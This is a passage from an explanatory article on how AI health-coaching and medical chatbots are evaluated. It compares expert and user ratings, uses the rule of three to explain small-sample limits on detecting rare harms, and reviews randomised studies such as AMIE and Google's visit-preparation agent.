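The team also tested the complete Personal Health Agent, which combines the coach, a data analysis agent and the medical agent whose summaries the physicians reviewed. They compared it with a version in which the three agents answered separately and an LLM merged their answers, and with a single agent that did everything. The team wrote background stories for 50 personas based on real health data. An LLM played each persona in a conversation with each of the three systems, which produced 150 transcripts.

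Heydari and colleagues told twenty people who were used to wearable devices to imagine they were the persona and read every transcript as "end-users". Five professionals with backgrounds in health coaching and digital health read the same transcripts as experts.

| | Complete system | Separate agents, merged answers | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall score, out of 100** | | | |
| Stand-in users (satisfaction) | 85.1 | 82.7 | 82.3 |
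| Experts (quality) | 84.8 | 70.8 | 65.2 |
| **Ranked best overall** | | | |
| Stand-in users | 48.7% | 24.8% | 26.5% |
| Experts | 80.0% | 15.6% | 4.4% |
| **Empowerment, out of 100** | | | |
| Stand-in users | 86.3 | 84.0 | 84.1 |
| Experts | 81.2 | 59.2 | 48.9 |

The experts and the stand-in users gave the complete system almost the same score. The experts found the weaker systems clearly worse, while the stand-in users found them nearly as satisfying. The two groups were asked different overall questions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the rankings show the same pattern. A developer who saw only the stand-in users' scores might conclude that the single agent was good enough, particularly since it was much cheaper to run.

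The experts disliked the single agent partly because it seldom asked the questions a professional would have. They gave it 38.6 out of 100 for clarifying questions, against 77.6 for the complete system. The stand-in users were not asked to rate this separately. Someone who reads a fluent, friendly answer may not realise that the agent should have asked about a medicine first.

The two groups can also agree and still miss a problem. The team told both to disregard numerical accuracy because the systems could calculate figures such as sleep duration slightly differently. Neither group was therefore asked to look for mistakes such as an agent telling Ruth that she was sleeping seven hours a night instead of five and a half. Both groups also read finished transcripts, so they didn't have to wait for answers. The complete system took an average of 205 seconds to respond, compared with 36 for the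 single agent, and a real user might have closed the app before the answer arrived.

### Advice for people living with cancer

The Dutch study, *COACH meets QUORUM* (Ng, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), involved real users and their own data. It tested advice in Healthy Chronos, a diary app where cancer patients and survivors record their sleep, mood, energy and activities. The advice comes from COACH, a system that uses an LLM to find patterns in up to three weeks of entries and combine them with lifestyle information from the cancer website kanker.nl.

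QUORUM is the team's evaluation framework. It gives each group questions that the group should be able to answer:

| Who judged | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 users | The advice fits my situation | 3.90 out of 5 |
| | I will follow the tips | 3.90 |
| | The tone is right | 4.32 |
| | The length is right | 4.16 |
| 6 cancer information specialists | The health information is correct | 4.02 |
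| | The tone is right | 3.73 |
| | The length is right | 4.00 |
| 2 developers | Claims about the diary match the diary | 79% |
| | The LLM retrieved the relevant diary data | 97% |
| | Health statements go beyond the website's text | 22% |

All three groups were positive overall. Users and specialists both liked references to specific days and activities in the diary, which made the advice easier to understand and trust.

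The specialists and users differed on tone. About a quarter of the specialists' 79 remarks criticised the tone or language, for example as condescending, too direct or unsympathetic. Twenty-two remarks asked for simpler Dutch. The users gave tone their highest score, and several found the advice easy to understand. Ng and colleagues suggest that their users may have been better educated than the wider population the specialists know. If so, the advice could suit the users in the study but still cause the problems the specialists described for other people.

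However, the specialists agreed little with one another about tone, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.15, compared with 0.60 for correctness. Even on correctness, one specialist's average rating was 2.75 and another's was 4.88. Ng and colleagues attribute this gap to differences in strictness, which is plausible, but it means that the overall score of 4.02 depends heavily on who was on the panel.

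The more serious split was over errors in the LLM's claims about users' diaries. The developers found that 14 of the 66 claims (21%) didn't match the entries. The LLM sometimes turned a weak pattern into a general rule or reported a pattern that wasn't there. Nothing in the users' or specialists' scores and remarks suggested a problem on this scale. The specialists couldn't see the diaries for privacy reasons, so they couldn't check the claims. The users could have checked their own entries, but a claim like "you sleep better after exercise" is easy to accept without checking. Ng and colleagues mention that people tend to believe what fits their existing views and rely too much on algorithms, which could explain this.

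The hallucinations look less alarming. The developers counted any health statement with details that the LLM hadn't found on the website, even if it only added nuts and yoghurt as examples of the protein-rich food the website recommended. Without such additions, the rate falls from 22% to 11%. Ng and colleagues found no hallucination that was wrong or harmful, but that is a medical judgment, and it would carry more weight if the specialists had reviewed the unsupported statements marked as such.

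The three groups did not judge the same set of answers, which limits the comparison. Users rated answers to one broad question about what was going well and what could improve, the specialists rated 50 random answers, and the developers checked claims from ten. When the developers worked separately, they agreed only about half the time on which claims failed to match the diary, and they settled their disagreements by discussion.

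### Why the judgments differ

Users probably rate weak advice more kindly than experts do mainly because they lack the experts' knowledge. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated LLMs' answers to questions like those a patient might ask. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between models, while the laypeople rated all the models favourably. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) found no significant difference between participants' ratings of answers that experts considered perfect and answers that experts considered imperfect. That study tested advice for people who are harassed or controlled through technology, so the problem isn't confined to health.

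Users also know things that experts don't. COACH advised one user to seek support from friends and family, but that user found social activities tiring and didn't want to be a burden. Another had already tried the recommended strategies without success. A cancer specialist who didn't know this would have had no reason to object to either piece of advice.

People's judgments also depend on whether they had the conversation or only read it. A user feels impatience or relief during the conversation, while an expert reading the transcript has to guess at those feelings. This may explain part of the disagreement over empowerment in the coaching test, but it can't explain the disagreement in the test of the complete system, where both groups read the same transcripts about other people. Something else, such as training or the questions asked, must have made the coaches so much harsher about the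 weaker systems.

Experts and users often answer different questions under the same label. In the test of the complete system, "empowerment" for the stand-in users meant that the agent helped them talk about changing their behaviour and made them feel capable of reaching the goal. For the experts, it meant that the agent let the user take charge of decisions. If an agent simply tells Ruth to walk at noon every day, she might reasonably rate it highly because having a clear plan makes her more confident, while a coach might reasonably mark it down for making the decision for her.

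Some of the disagreement is noise. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from LLMs, experts and laypeople rated how well replies soothed the person, helped them see the situation differently, or endorsed their view. Two experts agreed well on soothing (weighted kappa 0.80), while two laypeople agreed poorly (ICC 0.27). The average of several laypeople's ratings matched the experts' average better, at 0.53. The two kinds of coefficient aren't strictly comparable, but the results suggest that lay ratings contain information that is hard to see in one person's score, and that adding more lay raters wouldn't remove the whole difference. Small expert panels are noisy too, as the cancer specialists' scores for correctness showed.

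### Whose judgment counts for what

An expert's or user's judgment should count when that person can observe what the question is about and knows enough to recognise a good answer, but neither group is right in general.

Clinicians should therefore have the final say on whether advice is medically correct, whether it suits someone with a particular condition, and whether a symptom needs a doctor. If 19 users like a plan but a cardiologist explains why it is dangerous for people on a certain medicine, the users' ratings are no reason to keep it. Experts also need expertise in what they are rating. The five professionals who read the transcripts and rated whether the agents missed warning signs specialised in fitness, nutrition or sports. They can judge coaching technique, but a physician would be a better judge of a missed symptom.

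Users have the final say on whether advice fits their lives, whether they like its tone and whether it makes them feel capable. Experts can predict users' answers but shouldn't overrule them. However, the users who took part can speak only for themselves. When the cancer specialists said that the Dutch was too difficult, they were making a claim about other patients. Testing the advice with patients who read less easily would settle it. Users are also less reliable judges of whether they have understood something, as with Ruth's recovery score.

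Developers can check whether the app has described somebody's data correctly without asking for anyone's opinion, by comparing each claim with the recorded data. In the Dutch study, the people who found the errors were the ones who made this comparison, using the diary. Software can do part of the checking.

Expert judgment is of little use on a question that a study doesn't ask. Google's specialised coach had instructions to ask about relevant medical conditions, but not to suggest seeing a doctor before it had eliminated "all controllable factors". The problems that participants could choose included snoring and feeling tired despite enough sleep, either of which can be a sign of sleep apnoea. None of the rating questions for users or experts in the coaching test covered whether the coach should have mentioned a doctor. Both groups could therefore prefer a coach that sent people for help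 too late, so their agreement wouldn't show that the coach was safe.

### What an average hides

Experts and users answer different questions when they rate the same advice. Combining their ratings into one score makes it easy to compare versions of an app, but a gain in one group's ratings can offset a loss in the other's.

Suppose the makers of Ruth's app test a page that warns her not to change her tablets without asking her doctor. Users find the warning tedious and give the page 4.1 out of 5, while clinicians give it 4.5, an average of 4.3. When the makers remove the warning, users give the page 4.7 and clinicians give it 4.1, so the average rises to 4.4. By this measure the app has improved, even though it is now easier for Ruth to halve her tablet without realising the danger. A similar trade-off appeared in *Faithful or Just Plausible*, where the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated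 as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand.

Pooling all the individual ratings can be worse, because studies usually have more users than experts. In the test of the complete Personal Health Agent, each system received 1,000 ratings from stand-in users and 250 from experts. Heydari and colleagues reported the two groups separately. If they had pooled the overall scores, the single agent would have scored about 79 and the complete system 85. The experts scored the two systems nearly 20 points apart, but the pooled gap would have been only six points because stand-in users gave four times as many ratings.

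QUORUM reports each group's results separately, but it also averages them within each group. In the developers' average, a strong result for finding the right data (97%) would partly offset the one in five claims that didn't match the diary. Ng and colleagues reasonably expect systems that score around 4 or higher from every perspective to be more likely to do good, but their study didn't test this.

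A safer approach is to set a minimum score for each safety question, which high scores elsewhere can't offset, and let users' preferences decide between the versions that meet every minimum. The page without the tablet warning would then fail, however much people liked it. The makers would still learn that users found the warning tedious, and could work with them on a shorter one that clinicians also accept.

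## Small samples and rare harms

A minimum safety score can rule out an app only if the app gives dangerous advice during the test, and small tests usually miss rare dangers. If Ruth's app wrongly told one user in 2,000 to stop taking a heart medicine, a study with 50 users would have a 98% chance of missing the problem.

### No safety stops in 98 conversations

In October 2026, *The Lancet* published a study in which Google's AMIE, an LLM system that asks about symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses, interviewed patients before they saw a doctor. Schaekermann (2026) announced the publication for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had described the study in a March preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. AMIE isn't a health coach, but the study is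 relevant because real patients discussed their own complaints with an LLM while a doctor watched every conversation.

The patients had booked urgent appointments at a primary care practice in Boston. Up to five days beforehand, they chatted with AMIE by text, and AMIE finished by listing possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor they were going to see. That doctor received the transcript and a summary. A supervising physician followed each chat through screen sharing, with instructions to stop it if the patient or someone else was at immediate risk of harm, the AI caused serious distress, there was potential for clinical harm, or the patient asked to end the session. After each chat, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

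Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished the chat and 98 of those also went to their appointment. The supervisors didn't stop any of these conversations, but Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement. The preprint describes three such cases. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

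Six corrections in 98 conversations is about 6%, and the rate among similar patients could plausibly be from 3% to 13%. Some of these remarks may have been extra caution rather than corrections of a mistake. But two of the three remarks the preprint describes were about emergencies, and someone using a chatbot alone at home would have had no doctor to make them.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE was safer or less safe than the usual way of preparing for an appointment. A supervisor might not have stopped a nurse taking the same 98 histories either. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) accept in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that the study doesn't support numerical claims about how well AMIE works compared with the usual workflow. Patients also knew that a doctor was watching. Brodeur and colleagues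 note that this probably made them less likely to challenge AMIE with things they had read online. Such challenges can make an LLM's answers less safe.

### What zero can rule out

Suppose every conversation has the same chance p of needing a safety stop, independently of the others. The chance that n conversations all need none is then (1 − p)^n, just as it is for n trial sessions that all miss a design fault. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with zero stops, researchers set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

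(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 98 conversations with no stops, the upper 95% limit on the true rate of stops is 3.0%. If the true rate were any higher, a study of this size would have less than a 5% chance of finding none.

You can work out a simpler version, called the rule of three, without a calculator. Taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

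| Independent cases with no event | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17.1% | 18.8% |
| 98 | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% (1 in 1,000) | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.01% |

The true rate could be far below the 3% limit, or even zero, but a study of this size can hardly tell these possibilities apart. If one conversation in 100 needed to be stopped, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no such case in 98 conversations. At one in 1,000, the chance would be 91%.

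The 5% is a convention, and a developer worried about severe harm might want more certainty. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that works for any confidence level. For a 99% limit, the 0.05 in the formula becomes 0.01, and zero stops in 98 conversations is compatible with a rate of up to 4.6%.

Researchers also need more cases if even one harmful event occurs. The upper limit is then about 4.7/n instead of 3/n, so they need about 4,700 cases to put it at 1 in 1,000. If the event also happens to people who don't use the product, they need a comparison group as well. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller with a planned 1,250 patients, enough to put the limit for liver problems at 2.4 per 1,000 if none occurred. The researchers expected a few liver problems anyway,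 so they added a group of similar size that had not received the drug.

The formula assumes that all the cases test the same system. In the AMIE study, the team replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because responses were slow. If the two models differ in safety, the limit for each is about 6%, because each was tested in only about 50 conversations.

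### Stops, harmful answers and injuries

The 3% limit applies only to safety stops, and both harmful answers and injuries can happen without one. Suppose Ruth's app tells her that she can halve her blood-pressure tablet. That answer is harmful even if nobody notices. If a doctor is watching and ends the conversation, there is also a safety stop, but Ruth is unhurt. If nobody is watching and she follows the advice, she may have a stroke, or she may mention it to her pharmacist and come to no harm.

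*Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of Indian guidelines for intensive care, defines an adverse event as one in which care harmed the patient, and a near miss as one that could have caused harm but didn't. If a pharmacist catches an AI coach's bad advice before it causes harm, that is a near miss. Developers should count near misses because the next user may not ask a pharmacist.

In the AMIE study, whether a harmful answer led to a stop depended on the judgment of one supervisor, who had to decide during the conversation. The supervisor who asked further questions to rule out an emergency evidently didn't think the chat had to stop, but a stricter colleague might have. No supervisor stopped a chat, but the doctors who later saw the patients also assessed AMIE, and in one of 44 surveys from those who had read its transcript or summary, the doctor called preparing with it "somewhat harmful".

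The study provides even less evidence about injuries. Brodeur and colleagues checked patients' records eight weeks later to find out what had been wrong with them, but the outcomes they list don't include injuries caused by the chat. Every patient also talked to the supervisor afterwards, and nearly all then saw another doctor. Even if the team had looked for injuries and found none, the result would have applied to AMIE backed up by two doctors, not to a chatbot that people use alone.

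When researchers report no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly they looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. Thoroughness matters a great deal for chatbots. Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, used an automated check to sort conversations from a public information service. When clinicians reread 100 randomly chosen conversations that the check had rated good, they found clinically critical errors in four. The users were anonymous, so nobody knows whether any of them came to harm.

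### Many ratings, few observations

Developers often report how many ratings they collected, which can make a study look much larger than it is. Suppose five clinicians each rate the same 50 plans from Ruth's app, and none of the 250 ratings mentions a danger. The clinicians have seen only 50 plans, so the rule of three gives a limit of about 6% on the share of dangerous plans, even if the clinicians never miss anything. Using n = 250 would wrongly lower that limit to 1.2%.

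Repeated ratings do help researchers estimate an average score, but not as much as the same number of ratings of different plans. Researchers can calculate the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (ratings per plan − 1) × correlation between ratings of the same plan

If the correlation between ratings of the same plan is 0.5, the design effect for five ratings per plan is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The effective sample size is 250 / 3, or about 83, so the 250 ratings carry as much information as about 83 independent ratings. The effective sample size would be 250 if the correlation were 0. It would fall to 50 if the correlation were 1, because the other four clinicians would only repeat the first clinician's rating of each plan.

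The table shows what happens when developers add clinicians or plans, with the correlation still at 0.5.

| Plans | Clinicians rating each plan | Total ratings | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 83 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 95 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 99 |
| 250 | 1 | 250 | 250 |

With 50 plans, the effective sample size cannot exceed 100, however many clinicians rate them. By the same calculation, the 245 ratings behind the 99.2% safety figure for Google's coaching plans would provide about as much information as 82 independent ratings. Brodeur and colleagues avoided treating ratings of the same patient as independent by taking the median of three physicians' ratings for each patient, which left 98 observations instead of 294.

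Even the effective sample size can be too optimistic, because the formula ignores mistakes that the clinicians make on every plan. If none of the five knows that beta blockers slow the heart, they will miss the problem every time, and having them rate the plans again won't help. The developers need other raters, such as a pharmacist. If all 50 plans are for people without kidney disease, the developers need plans for patients who have it to find out what the app recommends to them. If all the plans are for a user's first week, even 100 clinicians can't tell how the app will respond when somebody reports dizziness in week three.

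The same limit applies to simulated conversations. A developer could have an LLM play 50 invented patients 600 times each and quickly collect 30,000 conversations. These would show how much the app's answers to the same patient vary. But they would cover only 50 patients, so they couldn't show that harm affects fewer than one in 10,000 real conversations.

### People missing from the sample

Brodeur and colleagues excluded people who were known to be pregnant, had a mental health complaint, needed emergency care or had a main language other than English. Patients also needed a computer, because the supervision didn't work on a phone. Most of these exclusions were sensible in a first study, but they mean that the 3% limit applies only to people like those who took part and not, for example, to pregnant women.

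Researchers can apply the rule of three to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, but the numbers soon become too small to be useful. If five of the 98 patients had kidney disease, zero stops among those five would be compatible with a rate of up to 45%. (The exact formula is necessary here, because 3/n is a poor approximation for so few people.)

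The people most often missing from coaching studies may be those most at risk from ordinary advice. Praise for eating less could harm someone with an eating disorder. A pregnant woman may need different advice about exercise and weight than she did before pregnancy. A person with low literacy may miss a warning in the middle of a long paragraph, and someone with several illnesses may get advice that helps with one and worsens another. Supervisors in the AMIE study noticed that conversations with older patients often took longer, partly because of long medication lists and complex histories. Only 39% of the participants said they were 50 or older, although people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits.

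A harm that is common in one small group can be rare overall. Suppose 1% of the app's users have an eating disorder, and the app gives harmful advice to one in 20 of them but to nobody else. The overall rate is one in 2,000. A random sample of 98 users has a 37% chance of including nobody with an eating disorder and a 95% chance of including nobody who gets the harmful advice. The developers would need to recruit about 300,000 people at random to find 3,000 with eating disorders. Recruiting from that group deliberately, with clinicians at hand, makes far more sense.

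People who would be excluded from a study can still use the product. Two of the 114 patients who started a chat with AMIE met the exclusion criteria, one because of pregnancy and the other because of a mental health concern. They had passed the screening because the reason recorded for their appointment wasn't what they wanted to discuss. Most health apps have no research staff to screen their users, so many more such conversations are likely.

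### When "no significant difference" sounds like "equally safe"

Brodeur and colleagues also had physicians rate the safety of treatment plans from AMIE and from the patients' own doctors, without telling them which was which. The ratings did not differ significantly (p = 1.0), but as in the study of dietary comments, this doesn't show that the plans were equally safe. The team made five such comparisons, four of the plans and one of the lists of possible diagnoses, and used a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by five and caps it at 1. The reported figure seems to be the corrected one, in which case the original could have been anything from 0.2 upwards.

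The comparison has other weaknesses as a test of safety. Many of the doctors had read AMIE's conversation before making their own plans, so AMIE may have influenced those plans too. And the researchers never showed AMIE's plans to the patients or their doctors, so nobody could have been harmed by following them.

A small study can miss a worrying difference even when it counts real injuries. Suppose five of 98 people who use an app come to harm, while none of the 98 people in a comparison group do. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small numbers, gives a p-value of 0.06. The researchers would report no significant difference at the usual threshold of 0.05, although the app may well have harmed one user in 20.

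To support a claim of equal safety, researchers can run a non-inferiority study. They decide in advance how much worse the new system could be and still be acceptable, which they call the margin. They calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the two groups, and can claim non-inferiority only if the whole interval is better than the margin. A tiny study can't succeed just by failing to find a difference, because its interval will be too wide.

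Suppose both the app and ordinary care harm 1% of people, and the developers want to rule out that the app raises this to 2% or more. To have an 80% chance of ruling this out, they need about 1,550 people in each group. If the harm affects one person in 1,000 and they want to rule out a doubling, they need about 15,700 in each. They can't use statistics alone to decide whether a doubling is the right margin, because that depends on how severe the harm is and what people gain from the app.

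*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports that AMIE's plans were non-inferior to those of primary care doctors over several visits. This is a stronger result than "no significant difference", but the visits were simulated with actors, and the result concerned the quality of the plans. A system could match doctors on average quality and still cause a rare, severe injury that doctors would have avoided.

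### What a rare harm means at scale

An app that causes one harm per 10,000 conversations would cause 100 harms a day if it held a million conversations a day. A study with 98 conversations would have a 99% chance of missing a harm this rare.

Risk also adds up for each user. If someone has one conversation with the app every day, and each conversation has an independent one in 10,000 chance of harming them, their chance of being harmed within a year is 1 − 0.9999^365, or about 3.6%. In practice, the risk would probably be uneven. Most people might use the app for years without trouble, while someone on the wrong medicine might be at risk in nearly every conversation.

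Whether 100 harms a day is acceptable depends on how severe they are and on what would have happened without the app, since people also get bad advice from websites, relatives and sometimes doctors. The benefits also grow with the number of users, so the total number of harms alone doesn't show that an app should be withdrawn.

However, an LLM can spread the same mistake much faster than human professionals can. A coach who doesn't know about beta blockers puts only their own clients at risk, and their colleagues may know better. If an update to Ruth's app introduces the same mistake, every user who takes a beta blocker is at risk on the same day.

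In about 43 minutes, an app of this size would also produce the 30,000 conversations needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000. But the harms among them would be difficult to recognise, and the users would already have taken the risk.

### What small studies are good for

A small study is much better at showing that a system is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. If a serious failure occurred only once in 10,000 conversations, a study of 98 conversations would have about a 1% chance of including one. A single case is therefore a strong sign that the failure is more common than that. Developers don't need to know the exact rate before they stop the study, find the cause and check whether other users could be affected.

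The AMIE team planned for this possibility by starting with a pilot of ten patients, then pausing recruitment while staff reviewed all the data, including the transcripts, and checked that the supervision worked. Ten conversations without a stop are compatible with a true stop rate of up to 26%, so the pilot could not show that AMIE was safe. But if the pilot had gone badly, only ten patients would have been exposed, each with a doctor watching.

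Small studies are also quick enough to repeat when the software changes. A study with 30,000 conversations might take so long that the developers replace the model before it ends, leaving them with a precise result for a system no longer in use. The AMIE team replaced its model mid-study, after only 50 conversations.

Developers can find rare dangers with fewer test conversations by deliberately including many dangerous situations, which is called enriched testing. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 with Ruth's app mentions chest pain, and the app fails to send 10% of those users for urgent help. The failure occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations. Developers would need to test about 30,000 random conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If they tested only conversations about chest pain, they would need 29 for the same chance.

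Those 29 cases have to differ in ways that matter, such as the person's age, medicines and choice of words. Some users will write "crushing chest pain", while others will mention a tight feeling at the end of a message about sleep. The test should also include harmless cases, such as a sore chest muscle after press-ups, because without them an app that sends everybody to hospital would get a perfect score.

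Researchers could usefully test AMIE on a sample enriched with emergencies. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that its ability to direct patients to emergency care has not been studied in the real world, because the clinic had screened out people who needed that care. Researchers could start with actors or written cases, so that no one with a real emergency depends on AMIE's answer.

The failure rate in an enriched test applies only to the kinds of cases tested. Three failures in 29 chest-pain cases don't mean that the app fails in 10% of all conversations. To estimate the everyday rate, developers also need to know how often real users mention chest pain and whether they describe it as the test cases do. If developers fix the app and it then handles 300 new, varied chest-pain cases without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1% of chest-pain conversations. If one in 1,000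 conversations is about chest pain, that limit is equivalent to one in 100,000 of all conversations. It covers only chest-pain failures, and the test can't reveal dangers nobody thought to include.

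## Randomised experiments with people who use the advice

Unlike ratings and trial sessions, a randomised trial can show whether people end up better off with AI advice than without it. It does so by randomly assigning people to the system or to a comparison group and then measuring what happens to them.

### What random assignment adds

Comparing people who downloaded Ruth's app with people who didn't could make the app look more effective than it is. People who download a health app may have already decided to change, and those who still use it after three months are probably the ones it suits. They might sleep better than everyone else even if the app did little to help. The app's makers could adjust for age, weight and income, but they couldn't adjust for an earlier decision to change, because nobody recorded it.

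Suppose instead that 200 people want the app, and a computer picks 100 of them at random to get it while the other 100 get a leaflet. The number of determined people, shift workers and beta-blocker users in each group then depends only on chance, and spring arrives at the same time for both groups. If the groups' blood pressure differs after three months by more than chance can easily explain, the likely cause is the difference between the app and the leaflet.

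This protection applies to the full groups that the computer assigned. If 30 people find the app irritating and leave, the 70 who remain are probably more patient or motivated than the leaflet group. Researchers should therefore try to measure everyone they assigned, including those who stopped using the app, and analyse them in their original groups. This is called an intention-to-treat analysis.

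Even a randomised experiment doesn't show whether advice affects health if it measures only a proxy such as confidence. It also matters whether the experiment records the decisions people say they would make about an invented medical case or follows their own behaviour or health.

### Experiments on invented cases

Bean and colleagues, a team led by the Oxford Internet Institute, gave each of 1,298 UK adults one of ten invented medical scenarios, which included a common cold and gallstones. They released the experiment as a preprint in 2025 and published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (Flashman, 2026) calls it the largest user study so far of chatbots giving medical advice to the public.

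Like role play, invented cases let researchers give many people the same problem. Researchers can also agree on the right answer beforehand and include an emergency without putting anybody in danger. A trial of people's own symptoms could test advice about a condition such as gallstones only if a participant developed it.

Such an experiment can also distinguish how well a model performs on its own from how much it helps people. Suppose researchers write a case about a man who wakes up gasping at night and falls asleep at his desk, both possible signs of sleep apnoea. When they paste the whole case into Ruth's app, it recommends seeing a doctor 90% of the time. When members of the public play the man and use the app, 60% decide to see a doctor. In a control group that uses a search engine instead, 55% do.

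The app's benefit over a search engine is then 5 percentage points, far less than its answers to the complete case suggest. An expert review of those answers would have measured only the 90%. The researchers can read the conversations to find out why people using the app scored 30 points lower. Some people may have mentioned the tiredness but not the gasping, and the app may not have asked. Others may have been told to see a doctor only after six tips about bedtime, and chosen one of the tips instead. Developers would fix the first problem by making the app ask more questions, and the second by making it put the advice to see a doctor first.

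According to Flashman, the weakest part of AI health advice is the conversation between the patient and the model. This is one commentator's view and can't replace the study's own figures, but it fits Afrasyab's finding that LLMs often handle missing information badly.

Developers could replace the human participants with LLMs that play users, which would be much cheaper. But a simulated user may describe every symptom in order and read every line of the reply, and the simulated users in the test of Verily's nutrition coach were unusually easy to diagnose. To find out how well simulated users predict results with real people, researchers need to give both groups the same cases, then check whether they make the same mistakes and whether the systems rank in the same order.

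Even real people have nothing at stake in an invented case. The case may also include a symptom they would never have noticed in themselves. If the chatbot asks a sensible question that the case doesn't cover, they have to make up an answer.

### Preparing for a real appointment

The Google study *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, October 2026) recruited adults in the United States through the Google Health app. It ran from November 2025 to May 2026, and the analysis covers 866 conversations with 802 people who brought their own health concerns and wanted to prepare for a doctor's visit.

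The control group used a chatbot with brief instructions to answer health questions and avoid giving medical advice. The other participants used either a standard or a concise version of an agent designed to prepare people for a medical appointment, and the team combined the results for the two versions. The agent gathered some background, explained what might happen at the appointment, answered health questions, suggested topics to raise and wrote a summary. Both systems ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the study tested the instructions rather than the model.

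After the conversation, 73.8% of participants who used the agent and answered a survey felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% in the control group. Agent users were also more likely to know what to ask (81.4% against 67.1%) and to be satisfied (74.0% against 62.0%).

The study provides much less evidence about the appointments themselves. Two weeks later, the team received 95 survey responses, 59 of them from people who had seen a clinician in the meantime. Among these 59, 71.7% of the agent's users and 69.2% of the control group (nine of 13 people) had raised the topics they had prepared. With so few people in the control group, the comparison can't show whether the agent changed what patients did.

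People felt better prepared after a structured conversation with an AI system than after using a loosely instructed chatbot. Because every participant had an AI system, the result doesn't show whether either was better than a leaflet or ten minutes with a pen and paper.

Another problem is how many people and conversations the analysis left out. The team randomly assigned 5,960 people, but only 1,656 started using the system, and the analysis includes 802, or 13% of those assigned. The team dropped conversations that were empty, were not about health, began outside the intended part of the app, or came from ineligible people. This left 46% of the agent's conversations but only 37% of the control chatbot's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

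The agent opens by asking about the appointment, so it may have drawn health questions from people who would have typed "hello" to the control chatbot and left. The people who remained in the two groups may therefore differ. One sign of this is that 35.2% of the agent's conversations concerned a specialist visit, compared with 22.7% in the control group. The agent's advantage in helping people feel prepared and know what to ask remained after adjustment for visit type and other recorded differences, but adjustment can't balance unrecorded differences the way random assignment would.

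### Was the more useful agent as safe?

Three primary care clinicians reviewed 272 of the completed conversations without knowing which system had produced them. They scored each step from 1 to 5. Tan and colleagues called a conversation highly reliable if every score for medical safety and appropriateness was 4 or 5. They called it highly useful if every score for comprehensiveness and fit with the patient's situation was 4 or 5. The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of conversations:

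| Clinicians' judgment | Control (83) | Preparation agent (189) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and highly useful | 42 (50.6%) | 122 (64.6%) |
| Reliable but less useful | 32 (38.6%) | 45 (23.8%) |
| Highly useful but not reliable | 0 (0.0%) | 5 (2.6%) |
| Neither | 9 (10.8%) | 17 (9.0%) |
| **All reliable conversations** | **74 (89.2%)** | **167 (88.4%)** |

The agent clearly produced more conversations that were both reliable and useful. Tan and colleagues also conclude that it did not compromise safety, and they describe useful but unreliable conversations as rare in both groups. The numbers are too small to support their conclusion about safety.

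The control chatbot's zero cases in 83 conversations are compatible with a true rate of up to 3.5%, which is higher than the agent's observed 2.6%. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.33, so chance could easily have produced the difference. But the agent's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 percentage points lower than the control chatbot's to 6 points higher. The data therefore neither show that the agent was more dangerous nor rule it out.

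The agent and the control chatbot had almost identical overall reliability figures, but these are imprecise. The agent's true rate of reliable conversations could be anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower than the control chatbot's to about 9 points higher. On medical safety alone, 93.7% of the agent's conversations received good scores throughout, compared with 96.4% of the control chatbot's. The team would have needed a large enough non-inferiority study to claim that safety was unchanged.

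About 11% or 12% of conversations in each group fell short on reliability, so the five useful but unreliable conversations also don't mean that the agent made more mistakes. If an agent makes most of its conversations more useful, some of the unreliable ones will probably become more useful too. Such conversations could still matter to patients, because thorough, well-tailored advice with one unsafe statement may be more persuasive than advice that is poor throughout.

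The scores are limited evidence about harm. Only one clinician read each conversation, so any problem that clinician missed would stay hidden. A safety score of 3 could reflect a missing caution or something much worse. The clinicians also reviewed only completed conversations, although 42% of those in the analysis ended early. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that people may have left because of the agent's failings. Similar numbers left in both groups, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show what the abandoned conversations contained.

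### An exercise coach tested against the same app without AI

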